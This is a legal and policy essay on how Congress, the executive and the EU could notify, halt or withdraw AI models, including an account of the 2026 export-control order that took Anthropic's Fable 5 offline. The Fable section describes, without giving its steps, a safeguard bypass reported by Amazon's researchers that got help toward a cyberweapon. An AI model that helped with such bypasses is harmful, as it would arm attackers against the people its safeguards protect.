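The effect of a spending ban depends on its wording. In 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, so a ban on buying a model might not stop an agency from using it. A ban on using any federal money to operate the model would also cover staff time, computers and electricity. It should apply to money provided by any law, because otherwise the agency could pay from another account.

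In 2003 Congress cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism, and the office that ran it closed. But Congress allowed some of the project's tools to continue for foreign intelligence, and *National Journal* reported in 2006 that parts of the project had moved to the National Security Agency under other names. An AI rider could fail in the same way if it named a product or an office, so it would have to describe what the model does.

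Congress cannot halt a company's own deployment by cutting off federal funding, because customers and investors pay for it. Congress could take away the company's federal contracts, which might persuade it to withdraw a model. But a company earning billions from private customers could give up the contracts and keep the model deployed. To stop it, Congress would have to regulate the company directly.

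The incoming Congress may soon try to use these tools to end the Iran war. *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026) reports that Democratic leaders have pledged to make this a top priority once they take over on 3 January.

### A 60-day halt rule drafted four ways

Suppose a deployer gives Congress notice of a frontier model on 1 March 2027. Sixty days later is 30 April. Congress could have written the rule in any of these ways:

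1. **Disapproval.** The model may start on 1 March, and Congress has until 30 April to pass a fast-track joint resolution stopping it.
2. **Notify and wait.** The model may not start until 30 April, and Congress can pass a joint resolution forbidding it before then.
3. **Lapse.** The model may start on 1 March, but permission ends on 30 April unless Congress renews it by law.
4. **Funding.** The model may start on 1 March, but no federal money may go to operating it after 30 April unless an appropriations law names it.

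The vote totals below assume that every member votes and that fast-track rules prevent a filibuster. A simple majority is then 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate, or 50 with the Vice President breaking a tie.

| Draft | Who must act | Votes if the President signs | Votes if he vetoes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | Congress, to stop the model | 218 and 51 | 290 and 67 | The model keeps running |
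| Notify and wait | Congress, to prevent the launch | 218 and 51 | 290 and 67 | The model launches on 30 April |
| Lapse | Congress, to keep the model running | 218 and 51 | 290 and 67 | The model must stop on 30 April |
| Funding | Congress, to keep paying for the model | 218 and 51 | 290 and 67 | An agency must stop; a company can continue |

The vote totals are the same in every row, but the people who want a halt have to find the votes under the first two drafts, while those who want the model to continue have to find them under the other two.

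Under the disapproval draft, Democrats could pass a resolution against a model that Trump's administration was using. But with majorities of 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate, they would be 31 and 11 votes short of overriding his veto. Under the lapse draft, Democrats in either house could end the same deployment by declining to renew it. A veto would not help Trump, who would need their agreement to keep the model running legally.

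The waiting draft gives Congress no more votes than the disapproval draft, but it keeps the model from running while members argue. That matters for a model that could do damage within hours. The wait would also delay a harmless or useful model by two months, which companies would resist far more strongly than a duty to send a notice.

The lapse and funding drafts would treat an agency much the same, but the funding draft has better enforcement. Officials who spend money without an appropriation can lose their jobs, and those who do it knowingly can face criminal charges, although prosecutors seem never to have brought such a case. The War Powers Resolution has no such personal penalties, and Presidents have ignored its deadline.

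Congress would have to enact whichever draft it chose, and Trump could veto that law as well. He would have particular reason to veto the lapse draft, because it would give either house control over his deployments. Democrats' best chance might be to attach it to something the administration wanted, such as new authority to deploy AI models in the military more quickly. Trump could then get that authority only by accepting an expiry date on it.

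### The TikTok law

Congress has already ordered a halt to a company's software. In April 2024 it passed a law requiring ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. The law was part of a larger foreign-aid package. It passed 360 to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and President Biden signed it.

The TikTok law mainly targeted companies other than TikTok. From 19 January 2025, it barred app stores from distributing the app and hosting companies from keeping it running. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user who got access through them. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. Congress could use the same approach against an AI company by fining cloud providers that keep running its models.

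The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok v. Garland*. It accepted that the government had a strong national-security interest in keeping Americans' data from China. TikTok went offline in the United States late on 18 January and came back the next day, after Trump promised to delay enforcement.

On 20 January, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the President certified to Congress that a sale was well under way, which Trump did not do. He renewed the pause several times, and the Justice Department assured Apple, Google and other companies in writing that they would face no penalties. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, a group led by American investors took over TikTok's US business. ByteDance kept just under 20%.

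The law may have helped bring about that sale, and the threat of enormous fines took the app offline for a few hours. But the next President could set the halt aside by declining to enforce it, even though Congress had passed it by large majorities, his predecessor had signed it and every Supreme Court justice had upheld it. An AI halt passed over Trump's veto would face the same risk from the start.

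Congress could reduce that risk by writing an AI law that lets state attorneys general, or people the model has harmed, sue the company directly. Only the U.S. Attorney General could seek penalties under the TikTok law, and courts are reluctant to make the executive prosecute anyone. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to let two states sue over the federal government's decision not to arrest more immigrants. These plaintiffs would still need to show a concrete injury in federal court, which could be difficult if the aim was to stop the model before it hurt anyone.

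## The executive's constitutional objections

A President can refuse to carry out a notice or halt law by claiming that it interferes with his constitutional powers to command the armed forces, control national-security secrets, conduct foreign affairs or supervise the officials who execute the law. The first three objections are strongest when the military runs the model. The objection about supervising officials matters most if Congress wants an independent board to regulate AI companies.

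### The Youngstown test

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which divides presidential actions into three categories:

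1. If Congress has authorised the action, the President has his own powers plus whatever Congress can give him, and he will usually win.
2. If Congress has said nothing, he is in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
3. If Congress has forbidden the action, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot regulate.

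A President who ignored a notice or halt statute would be in the third category, where Presidents rarely win. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the executive disregard a law allowing Americans born in Jerusalem to list Israel as their birthplace on their passports. It reasoned that the President alone decides which foreign governments to recognise and what territory they hold. Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of Congress in foreign affairs.

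The executive branch mostly relies on its own lawyers. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Justice Department, writes opinions that agencies normally follow. Courts do not have to follow them, and the office sometimes reverses its positions.

### Command of the armed forces

The Constitution makes the President Commander in Chief, and a legislature of 535 people cannot run a battle. In a 1970 opinion for the Office of Legal Counsel, William Rehnquist, later Chief Justice, defended Richard Nixon's decision to attack enemy bases in Cambodia. He argued that if the President needed Congress's permission for such a tactical decision, the title of Commander in Chief would carry no real authority. Choosing the software that finds enemy missile launchers seems at least as tactical as the decision Rehnquist defended.

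When Nixon vetoed the War Powers Resolution, he argued in the White House's *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542* (1973) that only a constitutional amendment could take away powers that Presidents had used for almost 200 years. He also predicted that an enemy would put off serious negotiations until the resolution's 60-day limit expired, and that American commanders might escalate to finish in time. He particularly objected to a rule that let Congress end an operation by "doing nothing and sitting still".

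Some of this applies to AI too. If a law required the Pentagon to switch off a defensive cyber agent on 30 April unless Congress renewed its authorization, an attacker who knew the date could wait until 1 May.

The executive branch itself later gave a good reply. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization* (1980), written by John Harmon during the Iran hostage crisis, concluded that Congress may impose the 60-day limit "as a general constitutional matter". Harmon reasoned that the extra 30 days for military necessity gave the President enough flexibility in every scenario the office could think of, and that under the limit he only had to persuade Congress that the forces were still needed. Three years before *Chadha*, Harmon also rejected letting Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution. An AI law with a fixed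 limit and a similar extension could rely on his reasoning, but one without an extension would be harder to defend.

Congress also has military powers, including the power to make rules for the armed forces. In 1799 it authorised the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from those ports too. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that a captain who had followed that instruction was liable for damages.

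For a military AI system, the objection is therefore strong against a law that lets legislators choose targets or turn off a particular agent in the middle of a battle. It is weaker against a general time limit and very weak against a duty to report. Even Nixon welcomed the War Powers Resolution's requirement to consult Congress.

Nuclear weapons would be the hardest case, because a binding law would regulate how the President gives the most important order a commander can give. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress has stated that the President's decisions to use nuclear weapons should continue to require positive human actions. But that statement is a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion, so it places little obligation on a President.

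The president's power as commander in chief has almost no bearing on a tax agency's fraud-detection model, and it is a weak argument against a law governing a company's release of a model. In the steel seizure case, Truman argued that soldiers in Korea needed the steel, and he still lost. The argument would be stronger against a halt order that also disabled a model the Pentagon was using in combat. Congress could avoid most of that dispute by exempting copies that the military runs itself.

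### Control of secrets

Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sent arms to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon, without telling the intelligence committees. After this became public in 1986, Charles Cooper defended the delay in the Office of Legal Counsel's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). He read the covert-action law's phrase "in a timely fashion" as giving the President "virtually unfettered discretion" to wait until disclosure could no longer endanger the operation.

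Cooper quoted John Jay, who wrote in *The Federalist* that some people with valuable intelligence would trust the President to keep it secret, but not the Senate or a larger assembly. The same worry applies to an AI agent inside a foreign network, because a useful notice would describe the agent's target, and a leak could allow the target to find and remove the agent. The Supreme Court also supported the President's position in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a security clearance case, by tracing his control over classified information to the Constitution.

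But in *Egan* the Supreme Court described courts as reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and a notice law would be such a provision. Cooper's opinion also has weaknesses that he partly admitted. He wrote in a footnote that "urgent time pressures" had kept him from analysing both sides fully. He cited *Youngstown* only in footnotes and never applied its three categories. He also accepted that Congress can usually show a legitimate need for information, because it has to decide on laws and budgets.

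The Justice Department soon retreated. In the White House memo *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action*, Nicholas Rostow (1989) described a draft letter by William Barr, who then headed Cooper's old office. Barr read the 1986 opinion as allowing delay only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to someone's life, and only while they lasted. President George H. W. Bush later told senators that when he did not give notice in advance, he expected to give it within a few days, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

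Secrecy is a good reason to limit notice of a military AI operation to a few members of Congress and to omit technical details, but not to withhold notice entirely. For a civilian agency, the administration would mostly have to argue that notice would reveal internal advice. But a notice that gives the model's name, its start date and the actions it can take without approval contains facts rather than advice.

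When a company releases a model to the public, most of the relevant facts belong to the company, and the President has no obvious privilege over them. The government could still withhold its own secrets, such as the results of the National Security Agency's classified tests, and could claim executive privilege over parts of a contractor's work for an agency. Executive Order 14438, the November order on contractors, tells them to withhold whatever officials consider privileged, but it does not create that privilege. A company might therefore feel free to tell Congress about its commercial product but not about the version it sells to the Pentagon.

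### Conduct of foreign affairs

Presidents say a country needs a single voice in negotiations. Cooper relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.

Donald Trump acted on a similar theory in 2020, when he withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over member countries. Congress had required 120 days' notice before the government formally notified the other countries that it was leaving. According to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*, the administration told congressional committees that withdrawal was in the national interest but did not wait the 120 days. The Office of Legal Counsel considered the waiting period unconstitutional. Some members of Congress objected that skipping it allowed the withdrawal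 to take effect before the next inauguration, without giving them time to act.

An AI notice law could run into the same problem if the administration were negotiating with an ally over a shared cyber agent, or with a rival over limits on autonomous weapons, because advance notice might reveal its negotiating position. The objection would be much weaker if the military were putting a new targeting model into service with no such negotiations underway.

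*Curtiss-Wright* is less helpful than it sounds to a President who defies a statute. Congress had authorised the arms embargo in that case, so the President was acting with its support. The Court made clear in *Zivotofsky* that *Curtiss-Wright* did not free Presidents from Congress's lawmaking power in foreign affairs.

Most civilian uses of AI don't involve diplomacy, although a State Department model that helps prepare for treaty talks would. A company's sales abroad are foreign commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. Even Cooper conceded that a President may need a statute to control Americans' activities on American soil for foreign policy reasons.

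### Control of officials who execute the law

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President. If he cannot control the officials who use that power, voters cannot hold him responsible for what they do. Under this argument, Congress cannot give an official the power to halt AI models and then protect that official from the President's control.

However, the President has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court required the Postmaster General to pay mail contractors a sum Congress had ordered, and rejected the idea that the President could excuse him from a clear statutory duty. Congress could write an AI notice requirement the same way, with a named official, a fixed deadline and a list of facts to send. The President could fire the official for complying, but the replacement would have the same duty.

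The executive's constitutional objection is fairly weak against a law that simply requires a civilian agency to report to Congress. It is strong against a law that lets a general or a civilian official halt a military model against the President's wishes, because that law would divide both the chain of command and the executive power.

When a company is releasing the model, Congress can largely avoid the objection by requiring the company to notify it directly. Lobbyists already file their disclosures with officers of the House and Senate. The notice would not pass through an executive official who could delay it, although the Justice Department would probably still have to enforce the law against a company that failed to notify Congress.

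### Could Congress protect an AI safety board?

For most of the past century, Congress could create regulatory commissions whose members the President could fire only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Roberts's view that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision turned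 the President's duty to carry out the laws into a licence to defy them.

An AI board with power to halt a company's model would almost certainly fall under this ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's rule: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." Writing binding rules, judging violations and suing in federal court all count as executive power, and ordering a company to withdraw a product would be hard to distinguish from these actions.

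The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. It upheld job protection for the Fed's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". A board that Congress created in 2027 would have no such tradition.

Congress could still protect the members of a board from being fired by the President if the board only investigates and advises. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes that the Court left room for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes a passage allowing independent agencies that help Congress with its own functions. A protected board could probably test models that developers or agencies gave it and report to Congress, but someone the President can fire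 would have to issue any halt order.

Congress might instead give the halt power to a lower-ranking official, since the Court did not decide how far the President may remove such officials directly. That looks risky, because the exception the Court recognised before *Slaughter* covered lower officials with limited duties and no policymaking role. An official who can take a product away from millions of people does not fit that description well.

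The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit presidential influence over commissions, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. These would work badly for emergency halts. If a five-member board needed three members present to act, a President who wanted no halts could block them all by firing three members.

Under a better rule, a temporary halt would start automatically after a defined kind of incident, and lifting it would require a quorum. Firing enough members to break the quorum would then prolong the halt. But a company could lose months of sales because of a political dispute it had nothing to do with, so the halt would need an expiry date or quick court review.

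Congress should be careful about creating a halt power that it may not be able to take back. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in *Slaughter* that lawmakers who want to reduce an agency's authority may need a veto-proof majority, because a President is unlikely to give up power he controls.

### Signing statements

A signing statement is a President's written comment on a bill he is signing. Presidents often use these statements to say which parts of a bill they regard as unconstitutional. A signing statement shows officials which duties the President thinks they may disregard, but it does not change the law or bind a court.

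The annual defence bill regularly attracts long signing statements. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), issued on 18 December, Trump listed 25 provisions that would make him give Congress information he considered privileged, and promised to treat them consistently with his authority to withhold such information. He also listed five that require a certification, notice or report before certain military or diplomatic actions, which he read as applying only when advance notice is "feasible" and consistent with his constitutional powers. This wording allows him to give notice most of the time but withhold it in the cases Congress may care about most.

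He also objected to two provisions that restricted funding until Congress received notice of certain actions. Cooper had argued in 1986 that Congress may not use funding conditions to make a President give up his discretion in foreign affairs. But Congress does not have to fund an operation at all, and Nixon wrote in his veto message that spending decisions were a proper way for Congress to influence foreign policy.

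Democratic Presidents object to reporting duties too. Biden (2024), in *Statement from President Joe Biden on H.R. 5009*, warned that a dozen provisions might require reports containing classified information or confidential executive material. Anderson (2018), in *What to Make of Trump's NDAA Signing Statement*, reports that Trump raised concerns about more than 50 provisions of a single defence act. Because Presidents object to so many provisions, an objection in a signing statement is weak evidence that a President will break the provision in question.

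In the 2018 statement, the White House (2018) also objected to the makeup of a commission Congress had created to advise on AI and national security. Members of Congress would appoint 12 of its 15 commissioners, although the law placed the commission in the executive branch. The objection did not concern whether Congress could receive advice about AI. Trump still welcomed the commission, which published its final report in 2021.

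According to Lawfare, the 2025 defence act set up a Pentagon committee to plan for advanced AI and told the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting AI from theft. Trump named neither provision in his statement. This is only mild evidence that he accepted them, because he introduced his lists with the word "including", which suggests they were incomplete. A law requiring notice before the military used an AI agent would be much more like the clauses he did name than these two provisions are.

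### Two broken notice duties

On 31 May 2014 the Obama administration sent five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. The law required the defence secretary to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before such a transfer, and he did not. Barack Obama had warned when he signed that law in December 2013 that its restrictions on transfers could be unconstitutional in some circumstances. The administration argued that a 30-day wait would have endangered Bergdahl's life.

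Congress had also barred the Pentagon from spending money on a transfer that broke the notice rule. In August 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon had illegally spent $988,400 on the exchange. Because no money was legally available for it, the spending also violated the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits spending without an appropriation. The GAO declined to judge whether the notice rule was constitutional.

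The House condemned the exchange by 249 votes to 163 in September, but the prisoners were already in Qatar and prosecutors charged nobody. The spending ban did give Congress's auditors a violation to rule on and a sum to calculate. An AI notice law could likewise bar spending on the operation of a government model until Congress receives the notice.

In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to each removal, but he fired them effective immediately, without that notice.

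Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to give them their jobs back. She reasoned that he could send the notice and fire them again 30 days later, so reinstatement would gain them little.

That reasoning is a serious problem for any law that requires notice without giving Congress power over what follows. If an agency started an AI agent illegally, a judge might likewise conclude that the agency could send the missing notice and continue. A statute could start the waiting period only when the notice arrives and require the model to stay off until the period ends. The statute should also avoid relying too heavily on an inspector general to classify deployments, because the President could remove that official and argue about the notice afterward.

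### Why courts seldom decide

Judges have several ways to avoid ruling on a dispute between Congress and the President. In 1990 Ronald Dellums and 53 other members of Congress sued to stop George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without a declaration of war. In *Dellums v. Bush*, Judge Harold Greene rejected the government's claim that the President alone could decide whether an attack counted as war. But he found the case premature because Congress as a whole had not taken a position and Bush had not clearly committed to fighting. Congress authorised the war the month after the ruling.

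Tom Campbell, a California Republican, and other House members sued Bill Clinton over the bombing of Serbia in 1999. The House had voted 427 to 2 against declaring war and 290 to 139 against withdrawing, and had tied 213 to 213 on authorising the air campaign, which Congress then funded. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the members lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The court noted that they could have tried to pass a law against the bombing, cut off its funding or impeach the President.

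The court was following *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that individual legislators generally cannot sue over a law or policy on the grounds that it weakens Congress. This rule is reasonable when the legislators' side has lost a vote, but less convincing when the President ignores a law Congress has already passed, because members may have to override a veto to pass another one.

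Members might have a better case under a notice law than in a dispute over war. In *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), the same appeals court allowed members of the House Oversight Committee to sue under a law that entitles any seven of them to request information from agencies. The government had refused to provide specific documents they had a right to. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, but the members dropped the case and the Court vacated the ruling in 2023. Congress could similarly name the members who must receive each AI notice, although courts might still refuse to hear their claim.

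A full house of Congress or an authorised committee has a better chance in court than individual members, but winning may take too long. In 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. An appeals court accepted in 2020 that the committee had standing, but McGahn did not testify until June 2021, after a settlement and after Trump had left office. An AI agent could finish its work, or go through many versions, in much less time.

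An AI company that loses money because of a halt order can sue at once, so courts are much more likely to rule on the powers of an AI board than on whether the Pentagon owed Congress a notice.

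## Halt powers in force and how they have been used

The Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 took two frontier models offline within hours, long before a court could have ruled on whether the company had to comply. Some other governments have written halt powers into their AI laws, but only the European Union's law covers general-purpose models themselves.

### From release to withdrawal

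Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending against cyberattacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

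On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Fable 5 was still running when that deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The directive took effect immediately and did not include the 90-minute deadline from the call.

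It barred all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the two models from everyone, while its other models remained available.

A ban on foreign users is an odd way to stop a dangerous model, since Americans can misuse it too. The ban led to a full halt only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. A company that had checked its users' nationality in advance could have kept serving Americans, and the government would have needed another law to prevent that.

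### Getting the models back

The order kept Mythos 5, a defensive tool, from some of its intended users for two weeks, until the government let Anthropic restore it to some US organisations on 26 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

In the meantime Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In the same post Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers and a significant share of computing power for its research. Anthropic presents these commitments as building on nearly two years of joint work, but a company whose best product is offline is badly placed to refuse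 such requests. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, describes the staged return as a "structured reopening" that existing AI laws almost entirely neglect. No published rule set out what Anthropic had to prove to get its models back.

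### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said a highly credible partner had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and get help with a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. On his account, the export controls were a reluctant last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, according to *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), although that executive order's early-access framework is voluntary.

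Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws that were already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this small, it would essentially halt all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic's later account was a little less reassuring. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of flaws, but its post of 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports, however, that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

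Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She read it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the change.

Anthropic's public case on the technical question is stronger than the government's, but almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to, and the government published none. The government also ended the emergency after a fix aimed at a single technique, which would be surprising if the threat were grave and general. Officials' concern about speed is reasonable. They heard about the problem on Thursday evening, and the model stayed available for roughly another day while they argued with Anthropic. That would have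 been a long delay if Amazon had found a more serious problem.

The choice of target also raised suspicion. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order, saying he had kicked the company out of his building "forever". An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, so none posed the same threat. That could be true, but nobody outside the government can check it without knowing the threshold.

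The two sides disagree less about whether a halt power should exist. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

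### The legal basis

The government kept its letter secret, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send without public consultation to tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had applied to every foreign national in the world.

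Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses and users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The section does not obviously cover a German accountant using Fable 5 for spreadsheets, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use. The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, is a better fit for a new and powerful model because it allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

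Both provisions still require an export, and it is doubtful that using a chatbot is one. The answer depends on what supposedly crosses the border:

- **The model's weights** are technology in the ordinary sense, so giving a foreign employee access to them probably counts. But Fable 5's weights never leave the company's servers when customers use it.
- **The model's answers** might count if they contain information needed to develop something already under export control, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.
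- **Access to the running model** is the weakest of the three. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it stated that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to a transfer, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

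In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. The bill is decent evidence of that but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### What Congress heard, and when

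If the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour rule had applied, the administration would have owed Congress a report by 5:21 p.m. on Sunday 14 June. *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reports that several lawmakers interviewed the following week said the order had shocked them and that they had not received a formal briefing. The company's customers had learned of the order on the night of Friday 12 June.

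On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to the Commerce Department (Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters, and whether Commerce would go through public rulemaking and consult other agencies before applying the control to everyone. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to hear them in a classified session. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) quotes them describing the order as "a significant new application of export control authorities" to advanced AI.

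Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, answered questions at a public House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his budget on 14 July, two weeks after the controls ended. He said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The members' question concerned a general rule, so he may be right about a temporary order to one company. Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government, according to Swift (2026) in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

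Senators were still asking for those standards on 4 August. In a letter released by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), they accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but objected to opaque and unpredictable decisions and insisted that officials using powers delegated by Congress keep Congress "fully apprised". Officials may have briefed some members privately during the summer, but members of both parties had to write letters to find out why a product with hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count, had been halted.

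### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

The administration got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. In late June OpenAI agreed to the government's request to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and it released the model more widely around 9 July. Perez says the company complied under protest. He traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of Commerce's current testing centre.

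Delaying a model is easier for a company than recalling one, because no customers depend on it yet. That alone could explain why OpenAI agreed, but the timing suggests that the order to Anthropic also influenced it. OpenAI received its request when Anthropic's models were still offline or had only just begun to come back. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had already told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not defy the White House after it. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first.

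Executive Order 14409 does not authorise licensing, but the two companies now had good reason to ask for permission. There was no published test for granting it.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's power over general-purpose models is in article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026. It lets the Commission request a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. "Request" is a mild word for it, because a developer that does not comply can face a fine. A full case could go like this:

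1. A panel of independent scientists sends the Commission's AI Office an alert that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The office can also begin on its own initiative.
2. The AI Office asks the developer for documents. If it needs more, it can test the model itself, and can demand access to the source code.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers measures that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
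4. Otherwise the Commission tells the developer what it plans to do and hears its response. Article 94 borrows this step from the EU's general rules on product enforcement, which give a company at least ten working days. In an emergency the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards.
5. The Commission makes its request and gives its reasons.
6. If the developer refuses, intentionally or through negligence, the Commission can impose the same fines as for breaking the Act's reporting duties, which for a large company means up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear it again.

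A developer that heard of the Commission's plan on Monday 1 March 2027 would normally have until at least 15 March to reply, whereas Anthropic had one afternoon to respond and received no written explanation of the threat.

The Act's text sets a lower bar for withdrawal than for the milder step of requesting measures to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can request those measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition and is subject only to the article's opening words, which let the Commission act "where necessary and appropriate". The EU's courts require official measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably need strong evidence for a withdrawal anyway.

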